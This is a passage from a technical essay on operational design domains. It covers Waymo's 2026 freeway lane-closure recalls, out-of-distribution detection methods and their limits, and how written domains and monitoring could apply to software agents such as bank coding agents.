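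On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway but let surface-street service continue. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from the cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working. MyNewsLA.com, in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, though Potter notes that it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

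Waymo filed two further recalls on November 19 and announced them the next day. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one recall was filed because, in what Waymo called unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It had not finished a fix, and at the end of November its only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had updated the software for that problem by November 6. Each recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers.

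Waymo also reports that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The cars could still be unreliable in closed lanes, because a rate averaged over all driving includes very few closures. Waymo reports more than half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Eleven incidents in that period come to fewer than one per 260,000 trips. If, for illustration, one trip in ten used a freeway and one freeway trip in 500 met a closed lane, the cars would have met about 570 closures and entered 11 of them, a failure rate of almost 2%. The real rate depends on how many closures the cars passed correctly, which the incident counts don't include.

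### Failures inside the domain, or a domain drawn too wide

Waymo and the DMV agree that the cars had trouble on roads where Waymo had declared them fit to drive. It is less clear whether the problem was with the cars or with the declaration.

The domain was arguably right, and the cars failed inside it. An ODD expresses what engineers designed for, and Waymo's engineers designed for freeways. Waymo reported the closed-lane problem as a defect and changed the software to correct it. The DMV also counts construction zones as part of the domain. Before it lifts the restriction, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles "within their operational design domain".

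A practical argument also supports this reading. If Waymo had declared a domain of freeways without construction, its cars would still have come upon cones and would have had to recognize them to detect that they were leaving the domain. A car that failed to recognize the closure would also have missed its exit from the domain and driven into the same lane.

Waymo arguably drew its domain too wide. A passenger or regulator who reads that the cars may drive on all freeways at all hours will assume that evidence supports this. After the spring recalls there was strong evidence against it, and Waymo changed the software and the approved scope but not the declaration.

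A wide declaration also reduces what a manufacturer has to prove. The California DMV (2025) proposed requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside the declared domain, so a manufacturer whose domain includes nearly everything has little to certify. If Waymo had excluded active construction, this rule would have required its cars to be able to detect and avoid construction zones before they carried passengers on freeways. This answers the practical argument above, because an exclusion can require the manufacturer to demonstrate beforehand that a car can detect the excluded condition, even though it does not give the car that ability.

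On balance, the record supports treating the failures as a defect in the spring, but as a gap in the cars' reliable range by the fall. In April, Waymo may have had little reason to expect that its cars would miss closures, so "defect" is a fair description. By the end of June, there had been 13 reported events and two rounds of corrections, the first of which had failed within a month. Waymo reopened freeway service relying on the second round, although it could not yet have measured well how that round affected rare closures. It could have kept trained drivers in the cars on freeways for longer, as it has done since November. According to Potter, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but if a rare condition causes the same failure again after a repair, the cars are not reliable in that condition.

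The choice matters less for floods. Weather services can often warn of heavy rain, so Waymo can exclude the risk without relying on the car to recognize it. Road authorities also know about planned closures. But a crew can close a lane at short notice after a crash, and a patrol car can start a traffic break anywhere. If the cars cannot recognize these events, the only exclusion that works is a broad one that they can check by location, which is why both the DMV and Waymo excluded whole freeways.

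### Learning a domain from performance data

Engineers can try to infer the domain from how the car has performed, instead of writing it from the design and discovering its gaps through recalls. *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2024) proposes a method for this. Its starting point is that engineers cannot deduce which conditions will cause trouble, because machine-learning components are opaque and the possible conditions are endless.

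The method describes conditions in human-readable terms and uses fuzzy behavior oracles to find the conditions in which the feature satisfies its requirements. In testing, an oracle is a procedure that decides whether a system behaved correctly. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true. For example, a 30 m gap between cars might be "short" to degree 0.6 and "medium" to degree 0.4, so a tiny change in the gap does not reverse the judgment. The method uses these judgments to partly automate writing conditional statements about the domain, which engineers can update after the feature is in service.

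As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a lane-change feature has made 10,000 attempts, and each record contains the rain, the traffic density, the gap and whether the car kept a safe distance. With gaps of more than 40 m, 99.9% of attempts succeeded in light rain and 97% in heavy rain. If the standard is 99.9%, the learned specification would permit lane changes in heavy rain only with a larger gap, say 60 m, provided the records supported that figure. A monitor can check this rule because the car measures both rain and gap size.

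Salvi and colleagues tested their approach on a lane-change assistant and report a 55% improvement in scalability, which allowed them to deploy the feature in a broader domain. Their method found conditions that the feature could handle but that engineers would otherwise have excluded. Waymo had the opposite problem in 2026, when its domain was too broad. The same data could in principle reveal that problem too, but a lane change is a short maneuver that cars perform constantly, so it produces much more data than the rarer encounters with closed ramps.

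The main objection is that such a method learns only from conditions that cars have already met, as Waymo's year illustrates. After April 19, a learner could have produced a rule against ramps with closure signs. That rule would not have covered the cones of May 18, and a rule about cones would not have covered the traffic break in November. Hogan expects developers to keep meeting and solving such situations one at a time, "recall by recall". Salvi and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, noting that developers may have to update the learned components, and then the domain, when a deployed feature meets conditions nobody foresaw.

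Even after cars have encountered a rare condition, showing that they handle it reliably takes many more encounters. If a car handles *n* closures without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 closures, the car would therefore need to handle about 3,000 in a row without a failure. At the illustrative rate of 570 closures in 40 days, that would take about seven months.

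The software may well change after engineers learn where it is reliable. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. The defect was in software releases from August 20, 2025, until the release of November 5. Records from early August would have shown the cars handling school buses better than they did a month later, though the declared domain hadn't changed. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Engineers therefore have to re-establish a learned domain, at least in part, after each software update.

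The records must also include the condition that causes the incidents. Suppose they list road type, weather and time of day but not lane closures, and that crews close lanes mostly at night. The method would link worse performance to freeway driving at night and flag it for exclusion. Excluding it would prevent many incidents, but only because most closures happen at night, and the car would still enter closed lanes by day.

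Fleets and simulation partly answer the objection. A fleet of 4,488 cars encounters situations in a week that one driver would not encounter in years, and Waymo can use what it learns from one car to update all of them. Engineers can also simulate closures that no car has met, with cones in odd places or signs facing the wrong way. But someone has to think of a situation before simulating it, and few engineers would probably have thought of a weaving patrol car.

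A learned domain could also be restrictive, treating any condition without enough records as outside the domain until evidence accumulates. The car would then have to detect when its surroundings are unlike those in the records, including in ways nobody thought to record.

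## What detectors of unfamiliar inputs can and cannot tell

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs unlike a model's training data. An operational design domain (ODD) has written limits, whereas the limits of a training set are unwritten and depend on what the cameras happened to record. An OOD detector therefore calculates a score for each input from values the trained model computes, and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold.

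Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes. A car's perception software does something similar for each object or pixel.

### New objects and new conditions

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has no label for. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for finding unknown obstacles on roads, includes office chairs, shopping carts, backpacks and fallen signs. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

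These shifts call for different responses. A classifier that has labels only for cars, trucks and pedestrians cannot label a shopping cart correctly, so a flag is always justified. The same classifier may still recognize a pedestrian at night, and flagging the image would then discard a correct answer. One event can cause both shifts. If a bridge closure sends a car through a tunnel, the light changes and the car may meet equipment that was not in its training images.

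Researchers also grade unfamiliar images by difficulty. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes near-OOD images as coming from unseen classes that resemble the familiar ones, and far-OOD images as very different in content. For a classifier trained on photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, photos of other everyday things are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

### Three scores

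A classifier's last layer produces one number *z*ₖ, called a logit, for each class *k*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The simplest score, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel in 2017, is the highest of these probabilities. With three classes and logits of 6, 2 and 1, the highest probability is 0.98. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, it is 0.51, so a detector that flags scores below 0.6 would flag the image.

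The energy score, from Liu and colleagues in 2020, uses the logits before softmax rescales them:

*s*(*x*) = log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Subtracting 3 from every logit in the first example gives 3, −1 and −2. The highest probability is still 0.98, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score, however, falls from 6.02 to 3.02. The energy score can therefore flag an image that produces weak evidence for every class, even if one class has a much higher logit than the others.

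A third family of scores uses the layer before the logits, where the network represents the image as a list of numbers called features, *e*(*x*). Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis distance in 2018. Engineers calculate the average feature list *μ*ₖ of each class in the training data, and a matrix *Σ* that records how much the features normally vary. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class:

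*s*(*x*) = −minₖ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ)

The matrix makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the average on only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, which is unremarkable, while an image 2 units from the average on only the second has a squared distance of 16.

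### What AUROC and FPR95 measure

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen familiar image higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. Researchers usually set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then report the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts, called the false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95). "Positive" here means "familiar".

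Suppose 18 of 20 familiar images score above 0.9 and the other two score 0.6 and 0.4. Five unfamiliar images score 0.85, 0.7, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.6 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images but also two of the five unfamiliar ones, so the FPR95 is 40%. Of the 100 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar image scores higher in 94: 90 involving the top 18 images, three involving the image at 0.6 and one involving the image at 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 94%. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss two in five unfamiliar inputs.

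Studies of road obstacles often reverse the convention by setting the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar areas and reporting the share of normal areas flagged by mistake. In the example, the detector would have to flag all five unfamiliar images, which would also flag two of the 20 familiar ones, or 10%. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) reports that four camera-based detectors reached AUROCs of 87% to 91% on unexpected objects in traffic, yet flagged 62% to 78% of normal areas at this setting. Some of these false alarms came from labeling, because parking lots and the backs of traffic signs had no label in one data set and counted as normal in the other. Even so, a car could not act on a warning that covers most of an ordinary road.

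### Easy and hard cases

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, tested their own detector and nine others on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, with ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. Their detector divides an image into parts, classifies each part and checks whether the training images contained that combination. For a picture of a dog and a shark in the ocean, an ordinary classifier focused on the dog and was 53% confident, while the confidence based on the parts was 21%.

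The table shows this detector's results when it is built on DINOv2, a large general-purpose image model. The last column is from a harder test in which blurred photographs, photographs taken in bad weather and drawings of the 1,000 classes also count as familiar.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC | FPR95 in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard: 980 other ImageNet categories (near) | 78.4% | 72.1% | 85.1% |
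| NINCO: images that people checked for overlap (near) | 57.7% | 81.3% | 71.4% |
| OpenImage-O: varied photographs (far) | 28.6% | 93.5% | 46.3% |
| Textures: surface patterns (far) | 18.4% | 94.4% | 47.4% |
| iNaturalist: plants and animals (far) | 10.4% | 97.5% | 28.0% |
| Average | 38.7% | 87.8% | 55.7% |

On the hardest set, the detector accepts almost four in five unfamiliar images, and none of the nine competing methods had a lower FPR95 on that set with this base model. The harder test raises the average by 17 points because the detector has to accept familiar things that look strange, and a threshold low enough to do that also lets more unfamiliar things through. A car faces the harder test because it has to tell unknown objects from known ones in the rain.

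Detectors that compare images with written descriptions show a similar pattern. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 61% on NINCO and 18% on Textures. On a smaller benchmark with everyday photographs as the familiar images, its detector accepted 37% of photographs of other things and essentially no handwritten digits.

A detector that works well with one classifier may not work well with another. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, trained on ImageNet by different methods. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. Training methods that raised the classifier's accuracy above the standard version's tended to make detection slightly worse. An operator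 that retrains its perception software would therefore need to test the detector again, even if the new software is more accurate.

The usual threshold would also be far too sensitive for a car. Rejecting 5% of familiar frames from a camera recording ten frames a second would give a false alarm every two seconds on average. Accepting 99.99% of familiar frames would cut that to about four an hour, but it would also let through a larger share of unfamiliar frames than the FPR95.

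### Driving images

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) used Cityscapes, a set of city street scenes, as the familiar data and Indian roads as the unfamiliar data. Two feature-based detectors separated them almost perfectly, with FPR95s below 1%. One fitted clusters to the features of the training images, and the other measured the distance to the nearest training features. Two detectors based on uncertainty about individual pixels failed, with FPR95s of 94% and almost 100%. The worse one had an AUROC of 9.5%, so it usually ranked an Indian street as more familiar than a Cityscapes one. The paper attributes the failures to averaging the uncertainty over the whole image, which can hide a large shift.

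These results favor features over averaged uncertainty for recognizing a change of place. But a car's map can already establish which country it is in, and a near-perfect score on this test does not show how well the perception software works there. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) examined this more directly and found that obstacle detectors trained on German streets marked many harmless parts of Indian streets as obstacles, and more of them at night. The finding comes from inspecting example images, without a measured rate, but it illustrates how a covariate shift can cause many false alarms in an obstacle detector.

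Benchmarks can miss such alarms. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the standard road-obstacle benchmarks score only the road and sidewalk, so they ignore mistakes on the sky, buildings and vegetation. Those mistakes would matter to any system that raises an alarm over the whole image. Another problem is that a threshold chosen to reject 5% of dry-weather images may reject a different share in rain. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes this weakness in earlier object detectors, whose developers set confidence thresholds in one set of conditions and reused them in others.

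### A proof that no detector works everywhere

Better methods might improve the poor results on near-OOD images, but there is a limit to what any method can guarantee. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no training procedure that sees only familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data, however much familiar data it has. They published a longer treatment in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

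Suppose, for example, that each input is a number and all the training examples lie between 0 and 1. In one world, unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, and the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no mistakes. In another, unfamiliar inputs also lie between 0 and 1 and make up 90% of what the model meets. The best detector there flags everything and is wrong 10% of the time, while the detector from the first world is wrong 90% of the time. The training data are identical in both worlds, so no procedure can choose the best detector in both from those data alone.

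In the second world, unfamiliar inputs are indistinguishable from familiar ones. But Fang and colleagues also proved that, even without any overlap, detection is not learnable by detectors of limited capacity when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Such detectors include ordinary neural networks, such as common fully connected ones. The number of possible digital images is finite, but a small color image of 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10^362,508 different values, and the detector would need the capacity to divide them in almost any way.

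Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that detection may be easier on real data. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough by itself. But if every unfamiliar input lies at least some known distance from every familiar one, a simple rule works, which is to accept only inputs closer than that distance to a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill in the familiar region.

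The rule may require an impractical amount of data. If a familiar region has 20 independent features and each feature's range is ten times as wide as the gap, the data must fill 10^20 cells. The rule also works only if the gap exists, and in the features a network has learned, a tractor may differ from a truck by less than two trucks differ from each other.

The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but not one that works well for particular kinds. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones, which agrees with the low error rates on iNaturalist. A manufacturer would have to state which unfamiliar inputs its detector is meant to recognize, and test it on those.

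### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A car's engineers care about unfamiliar inputs mainly because the software may handle them badly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should look for the bad handling itself. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer:

*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = *Ω*(*x*)}

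Here *f* is the model and *Ω* gives the true answer. The scope is roughly the range in which one component is reliable. They argue that researchers should rate monitors by the errors they catch, because a monitor exists to stop wrong answers, and a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones.

To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no others. They used three familiar data sets, nine unfamiliar sets for each, and two network designs. The unfamiliar sets contained new classes, images with altered brightness, blur or resolution, and images deliberately altered to cause errors. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more in the other sets.

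Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also discard correct answers. In one experiment, doubling the brightness of photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. Depending on whether the brightened photographs count as unfamiliar, a perfect detector would either reject all of them, including the 80% classified correctly, or accept all of them, including the 20% classified wrongly.

Krumpl and colleagues found the same difference in working detectors. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many of a network's layers, separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90%, but separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 50%, the same as guessing. The highest class probability scored 85% on the second task, although it was among the weaker methods for finding unfamiliar images. A manufacturer that chose its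 monitor from a ranking of OOD detectors could pick one that gives no useful warning of errors on ordinary streets.

The main reply is that errors can be measured only where someone has the right answers. Engineers can test a monitor against labeled images, but the car has no labels on the road, and labeled test images mostly resemble the training images. The car might handle an input unlike any of these images correctly, but nobody has evidence that it will. Flagging such an input is cautious in the same way as a restrictive domain, which excludes whatever the specification does not list. Guérin and colleagues allow for this policy, since they recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of error detection.

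Some monitors check for errors without needing the correct labels. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes one that checks for implausible object sizes and positions, and for objects that change label or vanish from one frame to the next. If the software labels an object a truck, then a building, then a truck again, it has misclassified the object at least once, even if every frame looks familiar. But comparing frames doesn't catch an object that the software misclassifies the same way every time.

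*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking a network's internal representation. Engineers first identify the features that an aircraft landing system relies on for its output, and in flight a monitor discards the output if those features are absent. This could catch an image that looks valid but leads the network to a confident answer for the wrong reasons. It would not catch an answer that uses the right features but combines them wrongly.

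### What a classifier's features leave out

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these scores are unsuited even to the more modest aim of finding unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a probability score measures whether the model is uncertain between its labels. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data, and this mismatch causes errors that no choice of threshold can remove.

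In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was given dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing. Detectors that rely on uncertainty can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier trained on ImageNet is unsure how to label them. Using the classifier's uncertainty to separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones gave an AUROC of only about 60%. A text classifier did even worse, accepting more than 90% of sentences from other data sets, which suggests that filtering off-topic requests to language models may also be difficult.

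Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- Training a classifier to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar examples improved detection on most benchmarks, but cost over 10 points of accuracy on familiar classes in changed conditions.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to its examples. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters.
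- Larger models helped slowly. Even with one of the largest available, a detector trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, because some unfamiliar images had the same features as familiar ones.

Estimating how common each input is in the training data does not solve the problem either, because rarity there does not determine how likely an input is to be unfamiliar. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare in the familiar data, but 2 is about seven times as common in the unfamiliar data as in the familiar data, while −2 is about 400 times as common in the familiar data. Calculating these ratios requires some knowledge of the unfamiliar data.

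The argument is convincing about what the scores measure, but a score can be a useful proxy without answering the exact question. The highest class probability is often wrong about unfamiliar images, but it is a fairly good guide to the classifier's own mistakes, which may matter more. A proxy is easier to rely on when its error rate is roughly known, but a manufacturer can measure a score's error rate only for the unfamiliar inputs it has collected. Li and colleagues found that the features best suited to detecting one kind of unfamiliar input were worse at detecting others.

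### An office chair and a closed lane

Suppose an office chair has fallen from a van and lies in a car's lane on a dry afternoon. The perception software has no label for chairs, so it labels the object a bicycle with a probability of 0.45. Scores based on confidence and on feature distance both flag the object, because the probability is low and the object's features lie far from every class. But the lidar measures a solid object about a meter high, and the car brakes and steers around it. The car as a whole handled the scene correctly even though the classifier was outside its scope.

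If the flag had triggered a full fallback, the car might have stopped in a live lane for an obstacle it could have passed. A milder response, such as slowing down and leaving more room, would have delayed the car by a few seconds and helped if the lidar had been wrong. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends partly on how the car responds.

Suppose a car approaches a lane closure on a freeway it has driven many times. The weather is clear, and the car's training images include thousands of cones. It recognizes each cone with a probability of 0.99, and the features are close to the training average. But the planning software gives more weight to a slow truck in the next lane than to the cones, and steers between them into the closure. Neither score signals a problem, because the images are familiar and the classifications are correct. The mistake happens in planning, which the detector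 does not examine. Some of the Waymo cars that entered closed lanes in May 2026 may have made this kind of error. Even a perfect OOD detector on the cameras would not have prevented it.

### Adding a flag to the declared conditions

An OOD detector can supplement the check of declared conditions because it does not need a list of them. A cracked lens, a new kind of delivery robot or a strangely painted road may produce unusual features even if nobody considered them when defining the domain. But a flag does not identify the condition that caused it or where that condition ends, and it comes only after the camera has recorded the scene. A car cannot give a driver ten seconds' notice of something already 50 m ahead, so the flag is better suited to reducing speed than to starting an orderly handover.

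The two checks are more informative together. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests show the software missing a pedestrian in 0.1% of frames in clear weather and 2% in dense fog. The detector flags half of the frames with a missed pedestrian and 5% of the others. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the software has missed someone:

| Conditions | No flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.05% | 1.0% |
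| Dense fog | 1.1% | 17% |

A flag in clear weather indicates about the same risk as fog without a flag. The calculation assumes that fog does not trigger flags, which is unlikely because detectors respond to changed conditions. If fog led the detector to flag 30% of the frames without a missed pedestrian, the 17% would fall to 3.3%. Engineers therefore have to measure the flag's error rates separately in each condition.

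*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a fuller version for cars that park themselves. The method traces each hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, back to measurable conditions like visibility in fog, rainfall, light and speed. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data. As the car drives, the network uses current measurements to estimate the probability of correct behavior and how uncertain that estimate is. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) likewise uses failure rates from testing before deployment as the starting probabilities for warnings on the road.

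Such a network depends on the limits engineers put into it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine theirs by fitting decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no rules, to simulated drives. Under one resulting rule, speeds above about 44 km/h are outside the domain in certain light, fog and sun conditions. Under another, speeds above about 57 km/h in the same conditions are inside it if rainfall is below a limit. Both rules apply to a car at 60 km/h in light rain, so an engineer would have to resolve the contradiction before a monitor could use them.

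## What a domain would be for a software agent

In driving, recognizing an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) relies on four things: a written boundary, conditions the car can observe, enough warning to act before anyone is harmed, and a safe state to retreat to, usually a stop. A software agent may lack any of them. Whether it has enough warning and a safe state depends largely on what it has already changed by the time it detects a problem. A written boundary and observable conditions matter even earlier, because an agent can't detect the edge of a domain nobody has described, or one defined by conditions it can't check.

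The closest thing most agents have to a written boundary is an assigned scope, the kinds of request the deployer has said the agent should handle. It usually takes up a few sentences of the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives the model before any user types anything. A typical scope, such as "Help customers with their orders", clearly covers a late parcel and excludes a history essay, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should help a customer write a complaint to the courier.

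Researchers rarely write tighter limits. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety. In 49 of them, the agent gets no rules and must rely on common sense. Another 19 state only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the word. Seven contain rules that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions, such as a ban on an airline agent changing a booking once the customer has flown part of it. Benchmarks reflect what researchers pay attention to, and companies may write better rules for their own agents. Still, the result suggests that the first requirement often goes unmet.

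### Conditions a program can check

A company that wanted to write down a domain for its agent could use at least six kinds of condition, and ordinary code can check part of each.

| Condition | What a program can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | The form or ticket type through which the request arrived | What the user is really asking for |
| Website | The address, compared with a list | Whether the page works as the agent expects and its contents are trustworthy |
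| Codebase and language | The repository's name, size and file types, and whether it has tests | Whether the code resembles code that the agent handles well |
| Tools | Which tools the agent has and whether they respond | Whether they are enough for the task |
| Permissions | What the agent's login allows | Whether a permitted action is appropriate in this case |
| Cost of error | The sum of money involved, and whether the system is live or a test copy | Damage to a customer's trust or to other systems that use the result |

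An agent receives the request, the web address and the source file as exact text, so it has no equivalent of rain on a car's camera lens. Its difficulty is working out what the text means.

That takes a person or a language model. If the agent does the judging itself, the check shares the agent's weaknesses, much like a car's own check for closed lanes. A separate model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

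Deployers can sometimes replace a judgment with a measurable limit. Instead of limiting a coding agent to "small changes", a company could limit it to changes of under 200 lines that leave the payments folder alone. Such a limit will allow some harmful changes and block some harmless ones, since a one-line change to a rounding rule can do more damage than a thousand-line renaming. Hong and colleagues describe an airline customer service agent that may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A developer could enforce a cruder version by blocking the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who wrote "I want my money back for this delay" would not be offered any.

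### Proposals for a written domain

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed extending the ODD from vehicles to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that nobody could evaluate the risks of a general model as a whole, because its developers had not defined an operating envelope and it had too many possible applications. Khlaaf suggested describing the operating conditions for one chosen application, then looking for hazards within them and ways the system could leave them.

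Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, gave a definition that fits any computing system. A system has requirements *R*, constraints *B* and a set of contexts *C* in which it should operate. Its domain is a set of pairs (*u*, *c*), where *c* is a context and *u* is how useful the system is in that context:

ODD = {(*u*, *c*) | (*u*, *c*) satisfies *R*, *B* and *C*}

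Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that can deliver 30 packets of data a second when radio interference is low, but only 10 when it is at its worst. A demand for 20 packets a second is therefore inside the domain when interference is low, but outside it when interference is at its worst. The boundary depends on how well the system has to perform as well as on its surroundings. Similarly, an unfamiliar codebase might be inside a coding agent's domain when an engineer reviews every line, but outside it when the agent's changes go straight to customers.

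Weyns and Andersson also maintain that every system has an ODD, even if no one has written it down, although it may be hard to specify for a system that includes a neural network. Their concept is therefore closer to the range in which a system is reliable than to a declared domain. An unwritten domain may be a real property of an agent, but a monitor can't check conditions against it.

The most detailed proposal is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, September 2026), a working draft. Its lead author is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Under the proposal, banks would issue a document called a Profile for each agent they deploy. Each Profile would contain a falsifiable claim that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, within a stated ODD, for stated kinds of action and under stated safeguards.

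Hsu and colleagues adapt their levels of autonomy, T0 to T4, from SAE International's levels, and the levels depend partly on who provides the fallback. Their ODD covers the use case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. They list 52 candidate use cases in finance. They also sort actions into twelve classes, roughly by how hard they are to undo, from reading a record to sending a payment or creating further agents. They list actions separately because an agent can do many more kinds of things than a car, so its surroundings alone don't determine the risk.

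Hsu and colleagues make exit recognition part of the ODD. An agent should notice when a request, or something it encounters while working, falls outside the domain the bank assessed. The Profile specifies whether the agent should then stop, decline or pass the matter on. For example, a market research agent should refuse to deal with margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money to cover possible losses. The claim has failed if an agent carries on after leaving its domain.

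One of their examples is a coding agent that may read code, run tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed change for a person to review. It may not merge the change, deploy it or access passwords or other secrets. Its domain consists of certain internal services, and its Profile lapses after one month or after any material change to the model, tools or safeguards. To qualify, the agent must score above a "mandatory threshold" in detecting the boundary, but the example gives no figure.

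The draft is useful mainly because it offers a bank a way to test whether an agent knows its limits, which is to give the agent tasks near and beyond its boundary and count how often it stops. It doesn't explain how an agent would recognize that it has reached those limits. It contains no results from real deployments, which Hsu and colleagues describe as the next step.

### Agents with no natural boundary

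Roads have edges, and engineers and regulators already have names for road types. Hong and colleagues distinguish domain-specific agents, such as an airline assistant that has only booking tools, from general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet for almost any purpose. In their review, all five benchmarks with checkable rules for the agent as a whole concerned domain-specific agents. A general-purpose agent's domain might be "anything a person can do on a computer", and no request could fall outside that. Waymo's domain has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

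One reply is that the domain should belong to a deployment rather than a model. The same model can run an airline's help desk and a bank's software team, each with its own written limits. Hsu and colleagues take this approach, which works for a company that deploys an agent for a particular purpose. It offers little to someone who installs a general-purpose agent on a laptop and asks it for whatever comes up that day.

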